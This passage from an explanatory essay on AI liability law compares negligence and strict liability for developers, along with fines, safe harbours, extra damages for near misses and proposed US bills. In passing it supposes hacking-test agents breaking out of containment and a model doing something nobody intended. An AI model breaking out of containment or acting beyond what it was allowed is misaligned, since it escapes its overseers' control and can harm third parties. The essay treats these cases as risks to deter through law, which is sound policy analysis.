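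Rules can help by raising the share of losses that victims recover. The EU's presumptions do this when a company withholds its test results. They work less well when a company has none, because it must disclose only evidence it has. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. The duty to test in *Borel* deals more directly with companies that haven't tested, since a court can ask what an expert would have discovered.

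An advantage of fines for not testing is that they don't depend on anyone being hurt. The European Commission can now fine developers of the most advanced models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they don't evaluate those models as the AI Act requires. For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, so even a 1% chance of that fine would add $12 million to the expected cost of skipping the test.

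Courts could also protect developers that look for hazards and act on them. American rules of evidence already stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, so a plaintiff should not be able to use OpenAI's new safeguards that way. This protection doesn't generally cover test results. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency (NTIA), considers how to prevent liability from stifling research, including through safe harbours.

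A broad safe harbour would be a mistake, because a company could document a hazard, release the model anyway and owe nothing. Hand's formula already gives careful companies much of the protection they need. A developer that writes "we cannot rule this out" and adds strong safeguards can argue that it took reasonable precautions. That admission mainly hurts developers that did nothing about the hazard. Some protection for incidents that a company reports promptly would be easier to justify, as long as victims could still claim compensation.

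### Strict liability for severe harms

Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing, and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careful, as people who use explosives already do in most US states. It still has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damages it would expect to avoid.

Strict liability removes the need to prove which test a developer should have run. In the hacking example, this would probably raise the share of losses that victims recover and make testing financially worthwhile. It also affects how much risky activity a company carries out. A developer that ran a hacking test as carefully as possible, but with ten times as many agents as it needed, might not be negligent. If it had to pay for any break-out, it would have a reason to run fewer. The victims of severe AI accidents may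 also have had no dealings with the developer and no chance to protect themselves, unlike a hospital that chose its chatbot.

The main argument against strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but collect only part of the benefit. American vaccine makers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several of them out of the market. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation scheme to handle claims instead. A developer might likewise withhold a medical model that would save many more people than it harmed. For a remote clinic with no doctor, withholding the model would be a worse mistake than releasing it.

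The case for strict liability is also weaker if someone else chose to do the harm. An attacker may use a model, a search engine and a university library, and a court would have to decide how much each contributed. But a developer that pays no damages has less reason to build good filters. Arnold (2023), in testimony to US senators, warned that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. Negligence may be a reasonable compromise, if courts treat such misuse as foreseeable whenever the developer's own tests indicated the risk.

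Very large disasters create a problem for both systems. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging extra damages in smaller cases. Suppose a developer's conduct had a 1% chance of causing an ordinary break-in and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million. Because the break-in had only a 1% chance of happening, a court could make the developer face that cost by adding $100 million to the damages for the break-in.

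This would turn a near miss like the one at Hugging Face into a serious financial warning. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of such figures applies fully here. If the true probability were ten times higher, the extra damages should be $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would at least give insurers a financial reason to estimate the probability, though their funds are limited too.

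US legislators have made several proposals on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, includes findings that product liability encourages safety and gives companies certainty. Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

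The SAFE AI Act's clause seems the most promising of these for severe harm, because it applies only when the model did something nobody intended. In those cases, the developer is usually the only party that could have tested and contained the model, and no attacker or professional shares the blame. Strict liability is harder to justify for a diagnosis that a doctor reviewed, where the hospital's choices also matter. For a disaster too large for any company or insurer to pay for, the threat of damages can contribute only a little to prevention, and governments would need rules that apply before release.
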